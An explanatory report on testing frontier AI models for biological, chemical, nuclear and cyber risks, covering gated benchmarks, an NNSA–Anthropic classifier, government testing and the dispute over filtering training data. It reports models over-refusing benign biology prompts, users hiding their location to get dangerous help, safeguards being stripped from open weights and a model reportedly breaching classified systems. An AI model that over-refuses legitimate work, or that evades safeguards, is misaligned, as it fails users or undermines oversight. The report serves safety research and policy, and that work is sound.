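Gated datasets keep the real material but limit who can get it. Anyone can download the WMDP questions, but researchers have to request the biology forget set. The papers in it were already published, so the restriction mainly protects the selection of papers. Biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu similarly told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to biological data, but that nobody should post it "where no one can track who downloads it".

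Restricted access creates a record of who has the data but can't stop an approved person from passing on a copy. It also slows research. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that its developers had finished but not released, because reviewers first had to decide whether publishing them would be hazardous.

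### How a controlled-access evaluation works

In a controlled-access evaluation, only approved people may see the questions, the detailed results or the model being tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, has published the rules it follows. A typical assessment goes like this:

1. SecureBio prepares the questions and keeps some of them as a holdout set, which it shares with no other organisation.
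2. The developer gives SecureBio access to an unreleased model, ideally with its safeguards on and also with them off.
3. SecureBio chooses the methods, runs the tests and analyses the results.
4. The developer receives overall scores but not the solutions, so it can't tune the model to particular questions.
5. The developer reads the report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.
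6. SecureBio publishes what it considers safe and says whether anything it removed affects the conclusions.

The developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it could collect the questions as they arrive. SecureBio forbids developers from training on any part of its tests. To detect violations, it compares a model's scores on the shared questions with its scores on the holdout questions, since a model that does much better on the shared ones may have trained on them. It also adds canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked copies easy to find.

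Testers need a version of a model without its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several forms of the same underlying model, its latest flagship. One had all its biological safeguards, another had the separate classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" form had neither the classifiers nor the model's trained refusals.

With the classifiers off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests on a task it should always decline, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the problem. The weakness mattered because an attacker may get past the classifiers, and because OpenAI may switch them off for trusted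 customers.

SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That was enough time to find and fix one serious weakness, but such a short test may have missed others.

SecureBio also has experts talk to the models, since fixed questions can miss things. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the model. They found that it tended to discuss dangerous subjects in general terms and leave out practical details. They judged that this would probably limit its help to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on the direction of their research.

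### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. Many include photographs or microscope images. The test focuses on tacit knowledge, which scientists learn by doing the work and rarely write down.

The questions are much harder to guess than WMDP's because the model has to select all the correct statements from a list. With five statements, for example, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

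The VCT covers dual-use methods but leaves out overtly hazardous material, so in that respect it is still a proxy. SecureBio still restricts access, because a set of worked solutions to practical virology problems could help someone who would misuse them, and because the test would lose its value if the answers entered training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the dataset is available to AI companies' safety teams, regulators, and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. The public can see the scores on SecureBio's dashboard, which covers models from nine companies over more than three years.

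Those scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in the autumn. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to the test's developers, quoted by the research group Epoch AI. SecureBio's current charts show an expert baseline of 21.6%.

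GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test designed to be more resistant to shortcuts, which suggests that tricks like picking the longest answer contribute little to the result. On other biology tests, it did better than earlier models in some areas and worse in others, so SecureBio doesn't regard it as a big step up.

The scores leave out any question that a model refuses, which can make comparisons misleading. In the April tests, one older model beat GPT-5.5 on a related test about human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered were probably unrepresentative. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, so its 52.0% is easier to interpret. These scores measure what a model knows when it answers, and an ordinary user with the safeguards on may get much less.

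A high VCT score also doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Trials with people come closer, but they need even more careful handling. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude 4 models produced better plans with fewer critical failures. To run the trials, Anthropic had to give people an unprotected model, and it could not safely publish their plans.

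The Frontier Model Forum took a further precaution with a laboratory study it funded, apparently the one Hong and colleagues later reported. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts had to review the results before publication and could decide when to release them. This is sensible for laboratory details, but the board could also delay a finding that the public needs. The board could reduce that risk by announcing that a result exists when it withholds one.

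### The nuclear classifier

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is especially hard because much of the important information is classified. A company whose staff aren't allowed to know the answers can't write a realistic test or tell whether a model's answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can make that judgement. It is the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

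Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (trying to get dangerous answers from it) in a secure environment. This let people with the necessary clearance judge the answers without explaining to Anthropic what made them right or wrong.

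The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, which they announced in August 2025. Each side had information that it couldn't give the other. The NNSA had to protect classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got round this in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
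2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic therefore received a description of what to look for, but not the secrets that explained why, and the NNSA didn't need to see any real user's conversation.

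The classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal something about the test. Every mistake was a missed worrying prompt, so the share of worrying prompts in the test must have been

overall error rate / miss rate = 3.8% / 5.2% = 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tool was tested on more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless. The tool raised no false alarms on those 80, which is a good result, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% could easily do the same, and even a rate of nearly 4% is possible. Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless conversations.

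The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. That is a more convincing test than the synthetic one, although Anthropic hasn't published how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

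If the most revealing indicators are too secret to share, the classifier can't use them, and better engineering can't fix that. The classifier may then miss a question whose importance only a weapons designer would recognise. Still, an imperfect classifier that runs on real conversations is more useful than a complete list of indicators that the government keeps secret.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The agency's laboratories have also been working with OpenAI, which has put its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for their researchers to use. The work is mainly scientific, but it gives people who understand nuclear weapons more experience with another company's models.

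The nuclear method may be hard to copy in other fields. One agency holds the nuclear secrets and has the legal authority to decide what a company may see. In biology, dangerous knowledge is spread among universities, companies and public journals, so no single agency could supply an authoritative list.

### Government testing

Governments can contribute knowledge about threats as well as about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested Anthropic's models before release. Anthropic says that governments know more than companies about what hostile groups are planning. Testers with that knowledge can focus on the kinds of help that a real group lacks.

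CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CIO Dive, the centre will also keep assessing models after release, which is useful because developers often change their safeguards later.

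DualChem is the first test from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped decide what the test should cover. Scale had chemists write the questions and PhD-level experts review them, then tested more than 30 models. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help.

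The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Refusing every dual-use question would be a poor solution because the test consists of questions that honest chemists might ask. The result instead suggests that models need information about the user, which the wording of a question can't reliably provide.

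The UK institute also studies safeguards directly, as in the experiment on filtering viral proteins. A government body is well placed to do this because it has no product to release.

Government testing in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a framework for checking the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026). The White House finished the framework in August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. Testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks therefore seems to depend mostly on separate agreements with companies, and the companies could let those agreements lapse.

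### Access for vetted scientists

The people who test and defend against biological threats need models that will discuss them, and so do many ordinary researchers. SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists, is one attempt to decide who should get what. It has three tiers:

- **Topics to restrict.** A narrow group with the highest risk.
- **Topics for verified researchers.** Potentially risky biomedical research that a model should refuse to discuss with the general public.
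- **Topics for everyone.** Harmless biology, including questions that come close to the boundary.

Verified researchers would thus get more access than the public, but not full access. SecureBio also designed BioTIER to help developers decide what to leave out of training data. Pannu told Axios that developers of biological models have had to guess which data is dangerous because no expert guidance existed, a problem that BioTIER partly addresses.

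Safeguards for the general public can be very restrictive. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the prompts that everyone should be able to ask. A week later, the model answered 56.7% of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous prompts. Vetted access is more valuable while classifiers make this many mistakes, because a scientist with a legitimate question would otherwise get no answer or have to use a less careful company's model.

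AI companies have begun to give some users more access than others. OpenAI says it reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for "trusted defenders". Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in June 2026 but tightly limited access to Mythos 5, the more advanced model that Fable 5 is based on, because of fears about cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how a company might vet applicants. The company checks who they are, whether they are trustworthy and what they want to do, then loosens only the safeguards that interfere with that work. It may also require them to secure their accounts and may monitor those accounts for suspicious activity, such as a login from an unexpected country. But a laboratory handling classified or commercially secret research may not want the company to read its conversations. Such users need stricter checks at the start because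 the company will see less afterwards.

A login's apparent location is weak evidence of who is using the account. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help with dangerous biology. A company would learn more by confirming with a university that a named person works there and has approval for the project, but this takes time and favours people at well-known institutions. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest scientist who has been approved.

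Governments may also set the conditions for access. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all its customers. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took good defensive tools away from people who needed them. Nationality is easier to check than trustworthiness, but it is a poor criterion for granting access to research teams that work across borders.

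Demand for vetted access will probably grow as governments use AI for biological defence. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Its scientists will need models that answer questions about pathogens.

### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a test was sound. A developer could choose easy questions, test a weakened version of the model or publish only its best results. Honest testers also make mistakes, which other scientists usually find by repeating the work, but nobody outside Anthropic and the NNSA can repeat the test of the nuclear classifier.

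The US government has been secretive about its testing procedures as well as its test questions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework, finished in August, was still unpublished on 10 September. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but attackers would probably gain little from knowing who runs it, how long it takes or what happens when a model fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence is possible.

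A test of Mythos shows how little the public may learn about such tests. At a Senate hearing in June, Mark Warner said that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in such systems. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. Without a published account, outsiders can't tell whether the model broke into the systems or only found vulnerabilities in them, or how much human help it had.

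Independent evaluators are the most practical answer. SecureBio sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It controls its own analysis, publishes its own reports and corrects its errors publicly. Developers of open-weight models use outside testers too. Reflection AI had Gray Swan and the security company Irregular examine Beam before release, while Reflection AI could still fix problems in every copy.

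Outside evaluators have limited independence when the developer controls their access to the model. An evaluator who is too critical might not be invited back, and one who gets only a few days can't test everything. SecureBio, for instance, acknowledged in its GPT-5.5 report that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would help more than further promises of independence.

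Redacted reports let readers check the method even when they can't see the questions. A useful report names the tests, the model versions and the dates, and explains how much the missing parts matter. Some readers will still suspect that the evaluator has hidden something important. A second evaluator with the right clearance could read the full report and confirm or dispute the published conclusions, which would remove most of that suspicion at little extra risk.

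Evaluators can also run public proxies alongside the secret test. If a model does well on both, outsiders can at least reproduce the public results. If the results differ greatly, someone should find out why. Li and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind between public and private WMDP questions. Evaluators have to repeat the comparison for new models, whose training data may now include the public questions.

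Outsiders can check some claims about safeguards without seeing secret material, since anyone with an account can see how a released model responds. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly and has found that safeguards can strengthen or weaken after release. One model's refusal rate for hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because its developer had added or tightened a classifier. Another model's rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Even an accurate launch report from the developer would have been out of date in both cases.

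## What developers have done and the dispute over the cost

Anyone with an account can check whether a released model refuses a request, but outsiders can't see what its developer removed from the training data. They have to rely on what developers publish, and most publish a sentence or two about it.

Filtering is at least a recognised practice. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists it among five current safeguards, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. The Frontier Model Forum also describes such measures as common, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all its member companies have outlined safeguards in their safety frameworks. But these frameworks are only plans, and Bengio and colleagues found that the 12 companies that published one in 2025 had followed through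 unevenly, in ways that outsiders find hard to verify.

### What developers disclose

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used safety classifiers to remove several kinds of harmful material from the training data, including CBRN material. OpenAI explains there that filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context, so most of the effective safeguards came after pretraining and the filters served as an extra layer.

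Google is vaguer about Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Google's safety policies cover hate speech, sexual content, private information and bad medical advice as well as dangerous instructions, so readers can't tell how much of the filtering, if any, concerned weapons.

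Neither company reports how much text it removed, the filter's error rates or the scores of a model trained without the filter. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a company that says it filtered its data used something like O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search, which deleted more than 8% of documents, or a classifier that removed a few hundred pages. Developers have a good reason to keep their search terms private, since a list of them would point to hazardous subjects. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the percentage of documents deleted or the points lost on a public benchmark.

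### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI had used those filters as one of several safeguards for GPT-4o, a closed model. An open-weight model loses most of the other safeguards, so its safety depends more on the filter.

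*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of the release, reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Halving a dataset is much cruder than filtering out hazardous documents, because it removes hazardous and harmless ones alike and leaves plenty of both.

To see how halving the biology data had affected the larger gpt-oss model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but was trained without that reduction. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two did about equally well.

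This is weak evidence against filtering. A fact that appears in many documents will remain in the training data when half of them are removed, and the two models probably differed in other ways too. The comparison also doesn't test the CBRN filter. Testing it would have required a second gpt-oss trained without the filter, and OpenAI has published no results from such a model. Wallace and colleagues conclude only that the reduction brought no easy gains. They add that the result may be mildly reassuring, because if removing biology text made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding it back.

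OpenAI based its decision to release the models mainly on other evidence. Its safety policy classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company asked whether a skilled, well-funded attacker could modify gpt-oss to reach that level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Even the most dangerous version its researchers could produce stayed below High, did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on nearly every biology test, and was at best slightly ahead of existing open-weight models.

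This test was much more useful than the sentence about filtering because it examined what someone could do with the weights, not just whether the released model refuses. The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, because they modified only their own model. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from the others and probably overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added.

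Another weakness of comparing each new model with those already available is that small increases add up. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If ten releases in a row each made open-weight models 3% more capable than the last, every developer could honestly call its own contribution marginal, but the total increase would be 34%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend as well as each release.

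### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison with and without filtering for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. During development, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. Moonshot removed the security material from both mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks.

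The launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, an earlier model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Moonshot therefore did the filtering after the main pretraining stage, and the new model presumably started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus", a phrase readers could easily mistake for everything the model ever learned from.

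Moonshot then tested how well several models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The scores below are the company's own, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
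| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained with the data had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing the data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from better general coding and problem-solving, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

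The model had three attempts at each task. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the chance of success on a single attempt, *p*, would follow from

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = score

By this rough estimate, filtering lowered *p* from about 54% to 43%. That would slow an attacker a little, but one who can keep trying would still succeed on most tasks.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the version trained with the security data would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model, while the filtered version it released did not. An attacker who already has DeepSeek's model may therefore gain little from K3.1 Pro, at least on tasks like these.

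Moonshot hasn't published the test, so nobody else can repeat it or judge how hard the tasks are. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government agencies separately tested K3 on a simulated attack with a long sequence of steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest open-weight model of June 2026 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Yet K3 solved only a third of Moonshot's tasks, so a score that low on Moonshot's test would not show that a model is safe.

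Moonshot may have had regulators in mind as well as attackers. According to AsiaOne, China proposed a week before the announcement to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot has still given outsiders more information than OpenAI or Google did, and other developers could publish the same kind of comparison at little risk.

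### Anthropic's case against filtering

Anthropic has published research on filtering but decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. In its 2025 experiment, filtering cut a model's margin above chance on hazardous questions by a third, with no obvious damage to its other abilities. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained on X in the first half of 2026 why the company considered filtering a poor fit.

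Wei acknowledged that filtering is attractive because nobody can extract knowledge a model never learned, even by stealing its weights. But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the model's abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't convinced that the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

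The other problem was that models can look things up. Wei expected this to matter more as they get better at doing their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering data related to this ability, but that didn't give it enough assurance. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when attackers find a new way past them. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few beneficial uses.

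Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, may have contributed to this view. According to one participant in the online discussion of Wei's post, Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from the model's training data. It hoped to keep Opus 4 below the capability level at which its policy requires stricter protections, known as ASL-3. Anthropic still released the model with those protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

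*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay from August 2025, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to acknowledge that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies then had to argue that their safeguards would keep extremists from using those abilities, rather than that the models lacked them.

This helps reconcile Wei's account with Anthropic's more encouraging experiment. A 33% reduction is a good result for a filter, but it isn't enough to show that a leading model with search tools can't meaningfully help someone build a weapon. Anthropic seems to have asked whether filtering could make its other protections unnecessary. It couldn't, but it could still be worth having as an extra layer.

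### O'Brien's replies

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's explanation but wanted more evidence before giving up on filtering. Wei had given no scores and hadn't described the filter, so readers couldn't tell whether broad filtering inherently harms a model's scientific ability or whether Anthropic had used a crude filter. O'Brien also asked whether the company had run the broad experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. The question is fair because Wei presented the heavy loss of scientific ability as what further work would probably have found, not as a measured result.

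He also asked what had replaced the deleted text. In O'Brien's own experiments, replacing the hazardous documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic used unrelated text, or didn't try teaching the missing harmless material afterwards, it may have overestimated this damage.

O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style questions or longer tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The answer could explain much of the disagreement. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did much better when the researchers supplied a relevant document, and an agent with a search tool can find such documents itself. If Anthropic tested agents, it could have found a much smaller benefit from filtering than O'Brien did, and both findings could be correct.

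More experiments would help, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that research on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. O'Brien and his collaborators wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size, but lacked the computing power. The expense would be a much smaller obstacle for Anthropic. One participant in the discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Training a series of such models would show whether filtering removes more or less knowledge of ordinary biology as models get larger, though it wouldn't settle what happens at the size of Claude. Publishing the scores would reveal almost nothing hazardous.

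O'Brien's most practical suggestion was to train two versions of a closed model. More than 99% of users would get a filtered version, which might cover biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the second version on the omitted material as well and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. Rathi and Radford had proposed a similar arrangement, and removable modules like GRAM's could in principle produce both versions from a single training run.

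This would answer much of Wei's objection if the people who need the advanced knowledge are few and easy to identify. That is plausible for specialised virology but less so for chemistry, which people use in farming, manufacturing and many other industries. The developer would also have to vet applicants, test two models before each release and guard the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and Wei now largely agree about tools, since O'Brien has also come to worry about models that look things up. They still disagree, mostly about how much useful scientific knowledge a model would lose if its training data were filtered well. Anthropic may already have data that would help answer that question.

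### Closed and open models

Wei's argument depends on Anthropic running its models on its own servers. Of the five safeguards that GovAI lists, monitoring and access control stop working once anyone can download the weights. Further training can undo much of a third, post-training. The other two are testing before release, which can inform the developer's decision but can't protect the model afterwards, and filtering. The importance of filtering was O'Brien's main point about open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on classifiers as Anthropic does.

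Similarly, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models, and find that it doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This is consistent with Wei, who is concerned about performance on related tasks, such as ordinary biology and chemistry. Tse and colleagues also accept that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

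The framework also recommends treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than closed ones. One reason is that a single skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no special skills can then use. The largest models have some protection because running or modifying them takes expensive hardware, so misuse of a model like K3.1 Pro is more likely to come from well-funded groups than from individuals working alone.

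A developer can also delay the release of the weights or limit who gets them. Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model, according to the framework it helped write. Selected security partners tested the model first. The company then offered wider access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. But once the weights are public, the model has only the protections built into it, so a staged release works best alongside filtering and doesn't replace it.

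Closed developers still have some reason to filter, because of the risk of theft that Wei mentioned. The value of filtering to a company like Anthropic depends partly on how likely it thinks a theft is. A company that is confident in its security and sells its models to scientists could reasonably decide not to filter. It would have much less reason to skip filtering if it planned to publish the weights.

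### Biology and cybersecurity

Whether filtering is worth its drawbacks also depends on the subject. In biology, a filter can target specialised knowledge that appears mostly in scientific papers and that most users never ask about. The people who need this knowledge are easier to identify than in most fields, and a model can't easily make up for missing facts by experimenting, because experiments need a laboratory.

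Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work because it draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, which are among the main things people pay AI companies for. A coding agent can also run a program, see that an attack failed and try again, so it can work out some of what a filter removed. Maier concludes from Moonshot's account that nobody set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability came with broad coding data. That slightly overstates the case, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks, but the released model scored 81% without them, which supports the main point.

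The two fields have also used different tests. Moonshot's test gave the model a program's source code and a short hint, so it measured reasoning about supplied material, where filtering is least effective. Most of the biology results come from questions answered from memory, where filtering is most effective. If researchers tested filtered biology models on long tasks with documents and tools, the difference between the fields might shrink.

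Removing security knowledge makes models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but a model that can't recognise a flaw is little use for that. Software makers can also repair a flaw once someone finds it, so delaying the release of a powerful hacking model gives defenders time to catch up. A delay is less useful in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a program. Filtering is therefore more attractive for biology than for cybersecurity, where there is a stronger case for giving defenders early access.

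Filtering probably reduces a model's usefulness less in some other subjects than in either field. Wei's example was research on controlling AI systems. A developer might not want a model to read about the methods used to supervise it, and few users would miss that material, so even a modest benefit could justify removing it.

### Could the same filters serve censorship?

All of these arguments assume that the developer wants to remove something dangerous. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that a filter will remove whatever its owner chooses, whether that is weapons research or the history of a massacre. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also covers refusals and output classifiers, but they consider filtering the deepest form of control. A model can't tell users about an event that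 was missing from its training data unless someone teaches it or supplies the information later. Users may also find the gap hard to notice, because the model may give an incomplete answer instead of a refusal, which would show that the subject is off limits.

The clearest evidence comes from China, where rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". Citing a 2024 *Financial Times* report, Ball and Hackemann describe how Chinese companies remove politically problematic material from their training data and build lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has prepared a collection of approved text for training. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Studies have found that Western models leave out some sensitive information when people question them in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the public text in that script has already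 passed through censorship.

The best reply is that censors gain little from research on hazardous knowledge. The Chinese companies were already filtering in 2024, a year before *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment. Filtering is also the slowest and most expensive of the methods that Ball and Hackemann examine, whereas a company can change a model's hidden instructions in moments at almost no cost. A government can also ban models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. Ball and Hackemann discuss bans themselves, and they want safety research to continue because models without safeguards would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to hurt people.

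This reply is weaker for tamper resistance. Someone who downloads a censored open-weight model today can often train it to discuss forbidden subjects, but methods that stop people from restoring knowledge of pathogens might also stop them from restoring knowledge of a protest. However, a filtered model can still use documents that people give it. This weakness troubles O'Brien in the case of weapons, but it would also limit censorship, because a newspaper report about a historical event is easy to supply.

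Ball and Hackemann want developers to show their data and methods at least to independent auditors, and researchers to build tests for suppressed information. They also argue for competition, so that people can turn to another model when one has gaps. Developers could start by publishing the subjects they filter, the share of documents they remove and some examples of mistakes, while letting auditors inspect the more sensitive details in private. The examples may matter most. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter often deleted news about the social and economic effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, a subject some governments would like to suppress. Nobody intended that, and outsiders know about it only because the researchers checked the deleted documents and published their findings.
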